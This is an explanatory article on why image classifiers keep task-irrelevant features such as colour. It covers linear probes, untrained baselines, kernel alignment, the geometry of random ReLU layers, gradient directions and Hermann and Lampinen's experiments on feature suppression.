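# Why neural networks encode features that are irrelevant to their classification task

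## What it means to encode a feature the labels do not need

A neural network that classifies images turns each image into a series of lists of numbers, one per layer, and computes its answer from the last list. These lists often contain more information than the answer requires. Suppose a network is trained to name the shape of objects whose shape and colour vary independently, so that red squares are as common as blue squares or red circles. Colour doesn't help the network identify the shape, and the training labels don't include it. Yet a simple classifier fitted to the network's hidden layers can often predict the object's colour.

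Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran this experiment with texture as a third feature. Each of their images shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. Each combination has 100 versions, rotated by up to 45 degrees and placed at random on the canvas. For each task, the networks learned seven classes from 3,430 images in which the features were uncorrelated. After training on one feature, the other two could still be read from the networks, less accurately than before training but more accurately than by guessing.

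A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The resulting numbers, called activations, form that layer's representation of the image. The last layer produces one score per class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training needs a label for each image, here the name of its shape, and a loss, a number that rises as the probability given to the correct label falls. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Gradient descent computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The pixels carry information about both shape and colour, but the label gives only the shape.

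### Probes and the untrained baseline

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a feature from a trained network's representations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes a linear probe, which computes softmax(Wh + b) from a representation h. The researcher fits W and b by minimising cross-entropy while the network's weights stay frozen. This problem is convex, so a bad result cannot come from a poor local minimum. Alain and Bengio mostly probed for the classes the network was trained on, but they noted that any other set of labels would work. To look for colour in a network trained to classify shapes, a researcher trains the probe on colour labels that the network never received.

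A probe with thousands of inputs can memorise its training images, so its accuracy should be measured on held-out images. That accuracy is first compared with chance, the score of a guesser who has not seen the image, which is one in seven, or 14.3%, for seven equally common colours. A layer encodes colour if a stated kind of probe beats chance on held-out images. The definition includes the kind of probe because accuracy may change with it. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats probing performance as a function of the probe, the network and the data used to train each, so a change in any of these may change the result.

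A linear probe measures how easily a linear classifier can read information from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so it cannot hold more information about the image than that layer does. Yet Alain and Bengio found that class labels became easier to read with depth. In ResNet-50, a deep image classifier, the probe's error on the network's own classes fell from 99% at the pixels to 31% near the output.

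A probe can often beat chance even on a network with random weights. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for handwritten digits before any training, and the random layers reduced the probe's test error from 8% to 2%. In Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, a linear probe read colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer. Suppose a probe on a shape-trained network reads colour with 60% accuracy. If the same architecture with random weights gives 20%, training has built up colour information, but if it gives 100%, training has removed much of it. The 60% alone is not enough to tell which happened, so every probe result needs an untrained baseline, meaning the same measurement on the same architecture with random weights.

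*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a significance test. (The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found "responses" to photographs of people in a dead fish.) The researcher makes B copies of the network with fresh random weights, trains the same probe on each, and counts the copies that do at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by B + 1. In one trial, linear probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews from each layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, using 1,000 sentences and 100 random copies. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. Sentiment can therefore be decoded from BERT's layers, but the result undercuts the claim that pretraining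 put it there.

### Encoded and used

A layer can encode colour even if the network's output does not depend on it. Suppose the last hidden layer has two neurons. One is +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and the other is +1 for red and −1 for blue. The output score for "square" is 1 times the shape neuron plus 0 times the colour neuron. A probe with these weights reversed reads colour without error, but changing the colour neuron from +1 to −1 does not change the score. A feature counts as used only if changing it inside the network changes the output, so colour is encoded here but not used. Real layers seldom have one neuron per feature, but the same is true whenever colour varies along a direction orthogonal to all the output weight vectors.

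Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, make this distinction one of their principles for reasoning about mechanisms inside networks. Huang and Chang (2025) demonstrate it in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*. They trained a vision transformer to count simple black shapes. This kind of network keeps a separate vector, or token, for each patch of the image and a summary token from which it computes the answer. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the total count from the token of a single object with over 90% accuracy, but replacing such tokens with tokens from an image that had a different count did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, the probe did poorly on the object tokens, yet swapping them could change the prediction. The study used one trained model and 20 pairs of images, and the count is the label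 itself, so it did not test an irrelevant feature. But if what a probe can read differs from what the network uses even for the quantity the network must output, there is little reason to expect the two to match for colour.

A case nearer to colour comes from language. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense could not help with such data. A probe still told past from present with 82.8% accuracy in one of their models, against 82.9% for the same model trained on an equal amount of mixed data and 50% for guessing. Two details weaken the parallel. The models started from pretrained word vectors, which already carried much of the tense information: in a separate comparison on the full training data, the simplest model's tense accuracy fell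 from 83.7% to 60.1% when the word vectors started out random. And tense never varied during training, whereas the shape network meets every colour and has to give red and blue squares the same answer. (The probe also had a hidden layer of its own, so 82.8% is not a linear readout.)

### How a feature can relate to the label

A feature is irrelevant if it is statistically independent of the label. Colour is irrelevant in the shape task because learning that an object is a square leaves every colour as likely as before.

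A feature can also go beyond what the labels need by drawing finer distinctions than they do. Suppose the classes are "airplane or dog" and "cat or ship". A picture of a dog always belongs to the first class, but so does a picture of an airplane, so the label does not determine whether a picture shows a dog. This makes "dog" a finer-than-label feature. Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, used a simple version of this set-up, with four clusters of points, two under each label. The network has to separate the two pairs but does not need to distinguish the clusters within a pair.

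The accuracy of a probe for a feature finer than the label should be compared with what the label alone allows. Suppose the probe has to identify airplanes, dogs, cats and ships, all equally common, and each label covers two of them. Blind guessing gets 25%, but a layer that encoded only the label would already allow 50%, because the label narrows four candidates to two. A probe that reaches 45% therefore doesn't show that the layer encodes anything beyond the label. A cleaner test is to train the probe only to tell dogs from airplanes, which share a label, so that a layer encoding only the label would leave it at 50%.

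Correlated features are a more familiar problem. Photographs of cows tend to have grass in the background, so a network can lower its loss by responding to grass, and it will then fail on a cow at the beach. The network encodes grass because the training signal rewards it for using this spurious correlation. The training signal does not reward encoding irrelevant features or features finer than the labels, so their presence still needs explaining.

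A feature can be independent of the label and still be useful, though. If the label were "red square or blue circle" against everything else, shape and colour would each be independent of it, but the network would need both. In the shape task, shape determines the label, so colour adds nothing once the shape is known.

### Learned similarity

A probe tests for one feature at a time. One can also ask which images a layer places close together, and this is its learned similarity. Take n images, subtract the average representation from each, and write the results as the columns of a matrix X. The matrix K = XᵀX then has one entry for each pair of images, the inner product of their representations: large and positive when the two activation vectors point the same way, negative when they point in opposite directions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations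 Revisited*, compare layers through matrices of this kind, which has the advantage that the layers need not have the same number of neurons. The comparison itself is a single number, the kernel alignment:

C(K₁, K₂) = Tr(K₁K₂) / √( Tr(K₁K₁) · Tr(K₂K₂) )

The trace Tr(K₁K₂) is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two matrices, so C is the cosine of the angle between the matrices, treated as long lists of numbers. For these matrices, C ranges from 0 to 1. Alleman and colleagues use it to compare a hidden layer with the labels and with the raw inputs.

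Four objects are enough to see it work. Let a layer have the shape neuron and the colour neuron from before, each at +1 or −1. Its similarity matrix is:

| | red square | blue square | red circle | blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red square | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| blue square | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| red circle | 0 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| blue circle | −2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The label matrix has +1 where two objects share a shape and −1 where they do not. The products of matching entries in the layer and label matrices add up to 16, the squares of the layer's entries to 32 and the squares of the label's entries to 16, so C = 16 / √(32 × 16), about 0.71. The layer's alignment with a matrix built from colour alone is also 0.71, because the layer encodes shape and colour equally strongly.

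Shrinking the colour neuron's values to +0.5 and −0.5 raises alignment with the label to 0.97 and lowers alignment with colour to 0.24. At ±0.1, alignment with the label is above 0.999 and alignment with colour is about 0.01, so colour is almost undetectable by this measure. A linear probe can still read colour perfectly by multiplying the small value by a large weight, unless noise or limited numerical precision interferes. In general, if the colour neuron takes the values ±a, alignment with the label is 1/√(1 + a⁴), while a noise-free probe stays 100% accurate for every a above zero.

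Kornblith and colleagues intended this behaviour. Their index, centred kernel alignment, is the formula above with plain inner products. It changes if one stretches a single direction, but not if one rotates or rescales the whole representation. They argue that the size of a direction matters because large directions recur across training runs and dominate the distances between images. Alignment is still related to probing. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that the index equals the normalised average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers, over a broad range of readout tasks, when large readout weights are penalised. This penalty explains the case of the faint colour neuron, which needs a weight ten times as large to be read at full strength.

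Subtracting the average, or centring, is easy to overlook but can decide the result. Suppose one layer encodes only shape, another encodes only colour, and each has an extra neuron that outputs 3 for every image. Their true alignment is 0, but without centring the formula gives 0.99. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) gives further warnings, including that common similarity measures often disagree and that centred kernel alignment approaches its maximum when there are few images and many neurons. An alignment figure therefore means little without a comparison figure computed on the same images, such as the untrained baseline.

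The gap between readability and similarity also appears in networks of realistic size. *IRIS* (2026) studies how vision transformers represent the orientation of striped patterns. A linear readout recovered orientation with a score above 95% in every model and layer, including layers where orientation no longer organised the geometry. The paper suggests that features more relevant to the task organised it instead, which is plausible but remains a guess.

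### Erased or ignored

Training a network to classify shape could plausibly have either of two effects on colour. The first is that training erases it. Hermann and Lampinen trace this view to theoretical work by Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, which holds that deep networks compress away information the task does not require, but they note that others dispute how general the effect is. If it holds for the shape network, a colour probe's accuracy should fall from its untrained baseline to 14.3%, and the layer's alignment with the label matrix should approach 1.

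The other view is that training merely ignores colour. The loss affects a hidden neuron only through the weights that connect it to the output. For the colour neuron in the two-neuron layer, that weight is 0, so the gradient of the loss with respect to its activation is also 0 and gives gradient descent no signal to change it. Colour should then stay as readable as it was in the random network. On this view, alignment with the label can still rise, because training can enlarge the shape direction and leave colour at its old size.

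## How an untrained network already groups inputs

A network with random weights already encodes colour, before training either erases or ignores it. A wide layer of random weights maps similar inputs to similar activations. Two red objects are more similar as inputs than a red object and a blue one, so their activations are more similar too.

### One random layer

Consider a layer of neurons that use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Each neuron's weight vector w consists of independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero, and for an input x the neuron outputs max(0, w·x). Let r be the cosine of the angle θ between two inputs x and y: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles. The similarity of their representations is likewise the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. (These cosines do not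 subtract the average, unlike the centred matrices described earlier.)

Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y affects w·x and w·y, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. A neuron responds to both inputs only if this direction is within 90 degrees of each, which leaves an arc of π − θ out of a full circle of 2π. Every other neuron outputs zero for at least one of the inputs and adds nothing to the inner product. Gulcu and Güngör (2019), in *Comments on "Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights"*, work out the average over the arc. Up to a constant factor it is

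∫₀^(π−θ) sin t · sin(t + θ) dt = ½ [ sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ ]

For two identical inputs θ is 0 and the integral is π/2. Dividing by this value and writing r for cos θ gives the similarity after the layer:

f(r) = [ √(1 − r²) + r(π − arccos r) ] / π

The inner product sums one independent term per neuron, so the measured similarity approaches f(r) as the layer gets wider. In *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, Cho and Saul (2009) derived this function as one of a family they call arc-cosine kernels, where a kernel is a function that assigns a similarity to every pair of inputs. They also showed that applying the function again to its own result gives the similarity after another layer, because each layer's output is the next layer's input.

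### Shape and colour in equal parts

Each object's input has two blocks of numbers, one for shape and one for colour, with a 1 in the place of the object's value and 0 everywhere else. The two blocks have the same length, so the input similarity of two objects is 0 if they share neither feature, 0.5 if they share one, and 1 if they share both. The table shows how similar these pairs are after passing through random layers.

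| The pair shares | Input | 1 ReLU layer | 2 ReLU layers | 10 ReLU layers | 1 layer of sign units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither feature | 0 | 0.318 | 0.494 | 0.872 | 0 |
| one feature | 0.5 | 0.609 | 0.684 | 0.898 | 0.333 |
| both features | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A sign unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Two inputs separated by an angle θ get opposite signs from a fraction θ/π of such units, so their similarity is 1 − 2θ/π, which equals (2/π) arcsin r, where r = cos θ. At r = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, a third of the units give the two inputs opposite signs, and the similarity is 2/3 − 1/3, or 0.333. Sign units are the limit of tanh, an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, when the weights are very large. With very small weights, tanh is nearly linear. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and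 statistical manifolds* (2026) finds that a random tanh layer leaves the input's geometry nearly unchanged when the weights are small and saturates when they are large. A tanh layer can therefore give the pair that shares one feature a similarity anywhere between 0.333 and 0.5, depending on the size of the weights.

Every column keeps the order of the pairs, but the spacing depends on the activation function. For ReLU the order is safe because the slope of f, (π − arccos r)/π, is never negative. Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, write f as a power series, which makes it easier to see where the numbers come from:

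f(r) = 1/π + r/2 + r²/(2π) + r⁴/(24π) + …

The constant 1/π is the 0.318 in the table. It arises because ReLU activations are never negative, so even two unrelated inputs get activation vectors that point partly the same way. The r/2 term carries over the similarity between the inputs. Because of the r² term, a random layer also begins to represent combinations such as "red square", which neither input block contained. In this example r is the average of two yes-or-no values, whether the shapes match and whether the colours match, and squaring it produces a product of the two that is nonzero only if both match. With two shapes and two colours, combinations account for about 7% of the variation between objects after one ReLU layer and 23% after ten.

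A linear probe can use these similarities to classify inputs. Suppose a probe is trained to tell red from blue using a red square, a blue square, a red circle and a blue circle. A simple choice of weights for the probe is the sum of the two red representations minus the sum of the two blue ones. After one ReLU layer, a red triangle, which was not in the training set, has a similarity of 0.609 to each red object and 0.318 to each blue object. Its score is therefore 2 × 0.609 − 2 × 0.318, or about 0.58. Because the score is positive, the probe correctly classifies the triangle as red, even though the network's weights are random.

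Daniely and colleagues prove a general version of this. For each architecture, they use its kernel to define a class of functions, and they show that a sufficiently wide random network can approximate every function in the class by adjusting only the last layer's weights, as in fitting a linear probe. Cho and Saul's experiments give an idea of how well such similarities can support classification. They used arc-cosine kernels in support vector machines, which classify an input by its similarities to training examples. This let them use the geometry of infinitely wide random networks without training any hidden layer. One task was to say whether a rectangle in a small greyscale image was wider than it was tall. Their error rates ranged from 22.36% to 25.64%, depending on the kernel, and the best earlier result from a trained deep network was 22.50%. On a second task, telling convex from non-convex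 regions, their error rates ranged from 17.15% to 20.51%, and the best earlier deep network result was 18.63%.

### When one feature dominates the input

Real features rarely contribute equally to the input. A large patch of saturated colour changes many pixel values by a lot, while a slightly different outline changes only the pixels along the edge. We can imitate this by scaling up the colour block until it makes up 80% of the squared length of the input. A red square and a red circle then have input similarity 0.8, while a red square and a blue square have 0.2. After one random ReLU layer, these similarities become 0.827 and 0.425 (0.590 and 0.128 with sign units), so the red square's representation is still much more similar to the red circle's than to the blue square's.

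The alignment measure from the previous section shows the same pattern after centring. For red and blue squares and circles, the raw input has an alignment of 0.97 with a matrix built from colour alone and 0.24 with one built from shape alone. After one random ReLU layer, the alignments are 0.97 and 0.25, so the layer barely changes the balance between colour and shape.

The calculation does not use the labels, so colour starts with the same advantage whether the network will learn to classify colours or shapes. Hermann and Lampinen could read colour best from their untrained networks, then shape, then texture. The calculation would fit that order, although they did not measure how much each feature contributed to the similarity of the images.

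A feature's starting advantage can also affect what a network learns later. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) distinguishes how well a feature predicts the label from its availability, or how easily a network picks it up. On photographs of birds against land or water, the networks relied on the background more than an ideal statistical classifier would, given how often background and bird type went together. Changing the background's availability also changed accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring availability in realistic data by how closely a feature lines up with the largest directions of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how much a training step on one input changes the network's output on another. In the theory, networks learn the features that line up well fastest. Both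 papers suggest that the input's geometry continues to matter after the first training step, but they study features correlated with the label, so they do not show that training strengthens an irrelevant feature.

### No special treatment for classes

In *Deep Neural Networks with Random Gaussian Weights*, Giryes, Sapiro and Bronstein (2015) show two things that support the account given so far. The pattern of positive and negative sums in a wide random layer preserves the angles between inputs up to a small error, and one can approximately recover the input from the layer's activations. Both results assume data with few underlying dimensions relative to the width of the layer. They also claimed that a random ReLU layer shrinks distances more for pairs of inputs at small angles than for pairs at large angles. Members of one class usually lie at smaller angles to each other, so if this were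 right, untrained layers would pull them together and already help to separate classes.

Gulcu and Güngör found a sign error in the derivation and reached the opposite conclusion. The error is visible for two inputs of length 1 at right angles. Each list of activations has an average squared length of ½, and since no activation is negative, the squared distance between the lists cannot exceed 1. The original formula gives an impossible 1.318, while the corrected one gives 0.682.

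In the example with equal blocks, objects that share neither feature keep 34% of their squared distance, and objects that share one feature keep 39%. (The corrected bounds for any pair are 25% and 50%.) The layer thus compresses large differences slightly more than small ones, which doesn't help to separate classes. Giryes and colleagues point out that a random network is not selective. If an object forms the same angle with a member of its own class and with a member of another, the layer treats both pairs the same way. In the shape network, the similarity between two squares therefore depends only on their inputs, not on their shared label.

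### What depth does

One or two random layers keep most of the differences between pairs of inputs, but many layers can gradually remove them. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) explained how in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, which studies random tanh networks with biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum. It is the same for every input, so it makes representations more alike. Large weights push tanh into its curved range, which makes representations less alike. Whether differences shrink or grow across layers depends on which effect is stronger.

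With small weights, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, where any two inputs become more alike from layer to layer until their similarity reaches 1. With larger weights, it enters the chaotic phase, where even nearly identical inputs separate and the similarity of every pair approaches a common value below 1. For very large weights, that value is 0. The boundary between the phases is where χ₁, the factor by which one layer stretches a tiny difference between two inputs, equals 1. Similarities typically took about 20 layers to approach their final value. Simulated networks with 1,000 neurons per layer agreed well with the theory.

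Over many layers, both phases gradually erase the information about which inputs were alike, including which ones shared a colour. In the ordered phase, a red square ends up as similar to a blue circle as to another red square. In the chaotic phase, the red square ends up as dissimilar to a red circle as to a blue one.

In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) calculated how quickly the similarity between two inputs approaches its final value as the inputs pass through the layers. The remaining difference shrinks exponentially, like e^(−l/ξ) after l layers, and in the ordered phase ξ = −1/ln χ₁. If χ₁ is 0.9, for example, ξ is about 9.5 layers, so the difference falls by nearly two thirds every 9.5 layers. At the boundary between order and chaos, ξ becomes infinite and information about similarity can travel much deeper. They also trained networks of many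 depths on handwritten digits and small photographs, and found that training worked only if the depth was not much greater than ξ. Dropout, which switches off random neurons, removes the boundary between order and chaos, because even two copies of the same input get different activations when different neurons are off.

For ReLU, the boundary is a single setting: no biases and a weight variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the neuron. *On the Impact of the Activation Function on Deep Neural Networks Training* (2019) proves that similarities still converge to 1 there, but more slowly than exponentially. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), the gap between a pair's similarity and 1 after l layers is approximately 9π²/(2l²) for large l, or about 0.004 after 100 layers. This approximation does not depend on the pair's initial similarity.

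The table shows the early part of this process. Sharing one feature instead of none raises the similarity by 0.5 at the input, 0.291 after one ReLU layer and 0.026 after ten. After ten layers, the probe that scored a red triangle at 0.58 would score it at 0.05, which is still positive but so small that a little noise can flip the answer.

Part of this loss is harmless, because it comes from a shift shared by all the representations, which centring removes. But even after centring, alignment with shape alone, measured on the four squares and circles, falls from 0.70 after one layer to 0.65 after ten. It continues to fall towards 0.58, the value for a layer that puts all four objects equally far apart, so that sharing a colour no longer affects the distance between two objects. Hermann and Lampinen found that every feature became harder to decode through the fully connected layers at the top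 of their untrained AlexNet, but those layers were only 29 neurons wide, so depth may not be the only cause.

### Where the formulas stop applying

The rule f(r) is exact only for an infinitely wide layer. The similarity of two objects that share nothing typically differs from 0.318 by about 0.07 in a layer of 100 neurons and by about 0.007 in a layer of 10,000. Even the narrower layer would usually rank the pairs in the table correctly, but errors can build up with depth. The theory for deep networks assumes that each neuron's weighted sum follows a Gaussian distribution, and *Gaussian Pre-Activations in Neural Networks* (2022) stresses that this assumption also comes from the infinite-width limit. The weights need not be Gaussian, and *Invariance of Weight Distributions in Rectified MLPs* (2017) extends the analysis of ReLU layers to more general weight distributions.

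Photographs and convolutional networks fit the example less well. Shape and colour do not occupy separate blocks of pixels, and a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so whether two images count as similar depends on more than the angle between their lists of pixels. *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* (2023) cites earlier work on convolutional networks in which the loss of distinctions between inputs with depth varied with the kind of input. Still, untrained networks of realistic design organise images in partly the same way as one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared randomly initialised versions of 79 vision architectures and found that they shared dimensions far more often than expected by chance, though these dimensions differed strongly from those of trained networks.

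Training also breaks the assumption of random weights, since each update makes the weights depend on the data and labels. But the rule for angles may not fail immediately. Giryes and colleagues passed 30,000 pairs of images through a trained 19-layer classifier and found that the angles mostly kept their order, with small angles shrinking by about 5% per layer, as the formula for random weights predicts. They grouped the pairs by angle rather than by shared features, so the result does not show whether training changed the similarity of images that share a particular feature.

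## Why training weakens irrelevant features without erasing them

A network trained to name shapes starts with random layers that already encode colour. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss that depends only on the shape labels. The formula for the gradient of that loss shows that training acts directly on only some parts of the representation, and colour can mostly lie outside them.

### Which directions the loss acts on

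Let h be the last hidden vector for an image, and let W be the output weight matrix, with one row per class. The scores are Wh plus a bias for each class, and softmax turns them into probabilities p. The vector y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the scores is p − y, so the gradient with respect to h is

∂L/∂h = Wᵀ(p − y)

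Suppose there are three classes with output weight rows w₁, w₂ and w₃. The first class is correct, and the network gives the classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Then p − y is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and the gradient at h is 0.2(w₂ − w₁) + 0.1(w₃ − w₁). The entries of p − y always add up to zero, because p and y each add up to 1, so every image's gradient is a combination of the same two difference vectors. With C classes there are C − 1 difference vectors, so the gradients at h span at most C − 1 dimensions.

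Hermann and Lampinen used AlexNets with 7 classes and 29 units in the last hidden layer. At any moment in training, the loss acts directly on at most 6 of this layer's 29 directions. Moving h along any of the remaining directions, of which there are at least 23, changes all the scores by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. The layer can therefore encode colour along these directions without raising the loss. If it encodes colour along the directions the loss acts on, the probabilities for a red square differ from those for a blue square, and the average loss falls when this difference shrinks.

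In an untrained network the output weights are random, so colour has no special relation to these 6 directions. On average, those directions contain 6/29, or 21%, of the squared length of the colour signal. If training removed colour from them and changed nothing else, 79% of the squared length would remain.

### How far the colour signal shrinks

Colour may remain in the hidden layer even in a direction that the loss acts on, because the network can stop using colour by shrinking either the colour signal in that layer or the output weight applied to it.

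In a network with two classes and a single output score, colour can be coded as +1 for red and −1 for blue. One linear hidden neuron multiplies this code by a, and its output weight is w, so colour adds wa to the score for red and −wa for blue. If colour is balanced and independent of shape, the average loss is lowest when wa = 0. Gradient descent with small steps changes w at a rate proportional to a, and a at a rate proportional to w, so a² − w² stays constant throughout training.

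Suppose a starts at 1 and w at 0.3, so that a² − w² is 0.91. When w reaches zero, a is √0.91, or about 0.95. The output no longer depends on colour, yet the hidden signal has shrunk by only 5%. If w starts at 0.9 instead, a shrinks to about 0.44. The hidden signal vanishes only if w starts at least as large as a.

Real networks don't follow this pattern exactly, because they use the same weights for every feature and every image. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for an image passes no gradient back, so a push of (0.2, −0.1, 0.3) becomes (0.2, 0, 0.3) if the second neuron is off. Different neurons are off for different images, and the resulting updates can point outside the C − 1 directions. Changes in lower layers also move h in whatever directions the weights above them allow. Finally, W changes during training, which rotates the set of directions that the loss acts on.

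Weight decay also pulls each weight towards zero, by adding a small multiple of the weight to its gradient. Hermann and Lampinen used a multiple of 0.0001. In plain gradient descent with their learning rate, a weight that got no gradient from the loss would shrink by only about 0.015% over all of training. But they used Adam, a variant that divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. In the common implementation, the gradient being divided includes the decay term, so weights with almost no gradient from the loss can shrink much faster.

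### Hermann and Lampinen's measurements

The gradient argument is therefore consistent with either a slight or a severe loss of colour information, or anything in between. Hermann and Lampinen measured how much information about irrelevant features is lost, using two sets of images. Trifeature is the set of coloured, textured shapes described earlier. Each image in the other set, Navon, shows a large letter made of small copies of a different letter. They call the large letter "shape" and the small one "texture", and rotate the two independently.

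| | Trifeature | Navon |
|---|---|---|
| Features | shape, texture, colour | large letter, small letters |
| Images | 3,430 for training | 3,250 in total |
| Classes per task | 7 | 23 |
| Chance accuracy | 14.3% | 4.3% |
| Units in AlexNet's last hidden layer | 29 | 95 |
| Directions the loss can act on directly | 6 | 22 |

The researchers trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one feature at a time, for 90 passes through the data. For each task, they split the images into training and validation sets in five different ways. Each split kept three values of every non-target feature out of the training set, so a network learning colours might have to identify the colours of squares, triangles and circles without having seen those shapes in training. This prevented a network from doing well on the validation images by memorising combinations of features.

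Hermann and Lampinen then froze each network and trained linear probes on its upper layers. In AlexNet, these were the last convolutional layer and the two fully connected layers above it. In ResNet-50, they were the final convolutional output before and after global average pooling, which replaces each channel's activations with their average over all positions. They tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for the probes and kept whichever was most accurate on validation images. Picking the best of many probes inflates accuracy slightly, so a result just above chance would be weak evidence that a network encodes a feature. It also inflates the accuracy of probes on untrained networks, so it matters less when comparing trained networks with untrained ones.

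Before training, probes could read both the large and the small letters from AlexNet's last convolutional layer with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. For ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% before pooling and slightly lower after it. On Trifeature, probes read colour perfectly from the untrained ResNet-50, as they did from AlexNet, and in both networks they read shape more accurately than texture.

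Training raised the accuracy for the target feature in both architectures, unless it was already perfect. It lowered the accuracy for the other features, but not to chance. Hermann and Lampinen call these changes enhancement and suppression. The irrelevant features were easiest to read from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and became harder to read with each layer after it.

The number of directions does not explain all of this. The limit of C − 1 directions applies at the last hidden layer, so if training weakened irrelevant features mainly by pushing on them directly, that layer should be the most likely to preserve them, but it preserved them worst. The untrained AlexNet already showed the same decline in its narrow top layers, so the narrowness of those layers probably accounts for much of the pattern.

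Irrelevant features were also suppressed in ResNet-50, which is harder to explain by counting directions. Its pooled layer normally has 2,048 units, so the 6 directions would contain about 0.3% of a randomly placed colour signal. The loss must therefore have affected these features mainly through shared weights, weight decay and changes in the output weights W, unless W happened to line up with the features from the start.

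### Objections to the experiment

One NeurIPS reviewer objected that Hermann and Lampinen had not matched the three features for difficulty. A model can identify a colour from a single pixel, but needs more processing to recognise a shape and still more to recognise a texture. Another reviewer pointed out that blurring an image removes texture first and leaves colour largely intact. Both points help explain why colour came first and texture last. They weaken the finding of suppression less, because it rests on comparing each feature with its own untrained baseline, using the same kind of images and the same kind of probe.

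A third concern, raised by a reviewer, was that AlexNet, with 61 million parameters, would overfit a training set of a few thousand images. The original architecture has that many parameters, but most are in the fully connected layers, which Hermann and Lampinen narrowed. Based on the usual layer sizes, fewer than 3 million remained. This is still a large network for 3,430 simple images, and the amount of suppression could be different on richer data. The experiment also does not show what happens in the earlier layers.

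A linear probe's accuracy might also fall because training rearranged the feature into a form a linear classifier cannot read, rather than removing it. Hermann and Lampinen tested for this in a separate experiment with lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a linear layer can extract. The other half contained a hard one, the exclusive-or of two inputs, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the researchers varied how often the easy one did.

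As the easy feature became more reliable, the networks relied on it more and the hard feature became difficult to decode. Probes with a hidden layer, trained on 2,048 examples, recovered the hard feature only slightly better than linear probes did. In this case, the network had not simply moved the feature into a nonlinear code that a small probe could find.

When the easy feature matched the label only half the time, and so was irrelevant to the task, probes could still decode it with relatively high accuracy. They could also read the value of a single input with about 80% accuracy, whether or not the feature it belonged to predicted the label. But they could reliably read the hard feature only when the network used it. A linear probe could not read it before training, so training had little to preserve.

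In one condition, the easy feature matched the label 65% of the time. Before training, probes decoded it with about 75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probe accuracy rose early in training, while the network relied on the easy feature, and then declined as the network learned the more reliable hard feature, though it never fell to chance.

### Suppression of useful features

Training can suppress even features that are relevant to the task. Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks on images in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. Colour was almost perfectly decodable from the trained AlexNet, but shape was less decodable than before training in two of the three layers. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, shape was more decodable, and texture became less decodable in the last convolutional layer.

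This may be because p − y in the gradient formula is close to zero once colour alone gives the correct class a probability close to 1, so the loss provides almost no gradient for improving shape. A network can thus stop learning a useful feature because another feature has already lowered the loss. The indirect changes that weaken irrelevant features can then weaken the useful feature too.

In one set of experiments, the target feature predicted the label perfectly, and the researchers varied the probability that a second feature matched it. Across most of the range, this probability generally made surprisingly little difference to how much training preserved or suppressed the second feature. The second feature became slightly more readable than before training only at a probability of 0.9. A feature's decline during training is therefore poor evidence that it was unrelated to the label.

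### Position, size and pose

Some properties that the labels don't cover become easier to read as a network trains. *Deep CNNs and the Ventral Visual Stream* (Yamins, 2025) presents results that Yamins published with Hong, Majaj and DiCarlo in 2016. They trained a convolutional network to categorise objects in photographs and tested how well simple readouts could estimate an object's position, size and pose. These properties are often called category-orthogonal because changing them doesn't change the object's category. For example, a plane can appear anywhere in a photograph and face any direction.

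Object position became easier to read as the network trained on categories, though one might expect a good object classifier to discard such information. In the trained network, it also became easier to read with each layer. Yamins reports the same increase across layers for every non-category property the group could measure in its test images, including three-dimensional size and rotation. Estimates of several of these properties also improved as categorisation accuracy rose.

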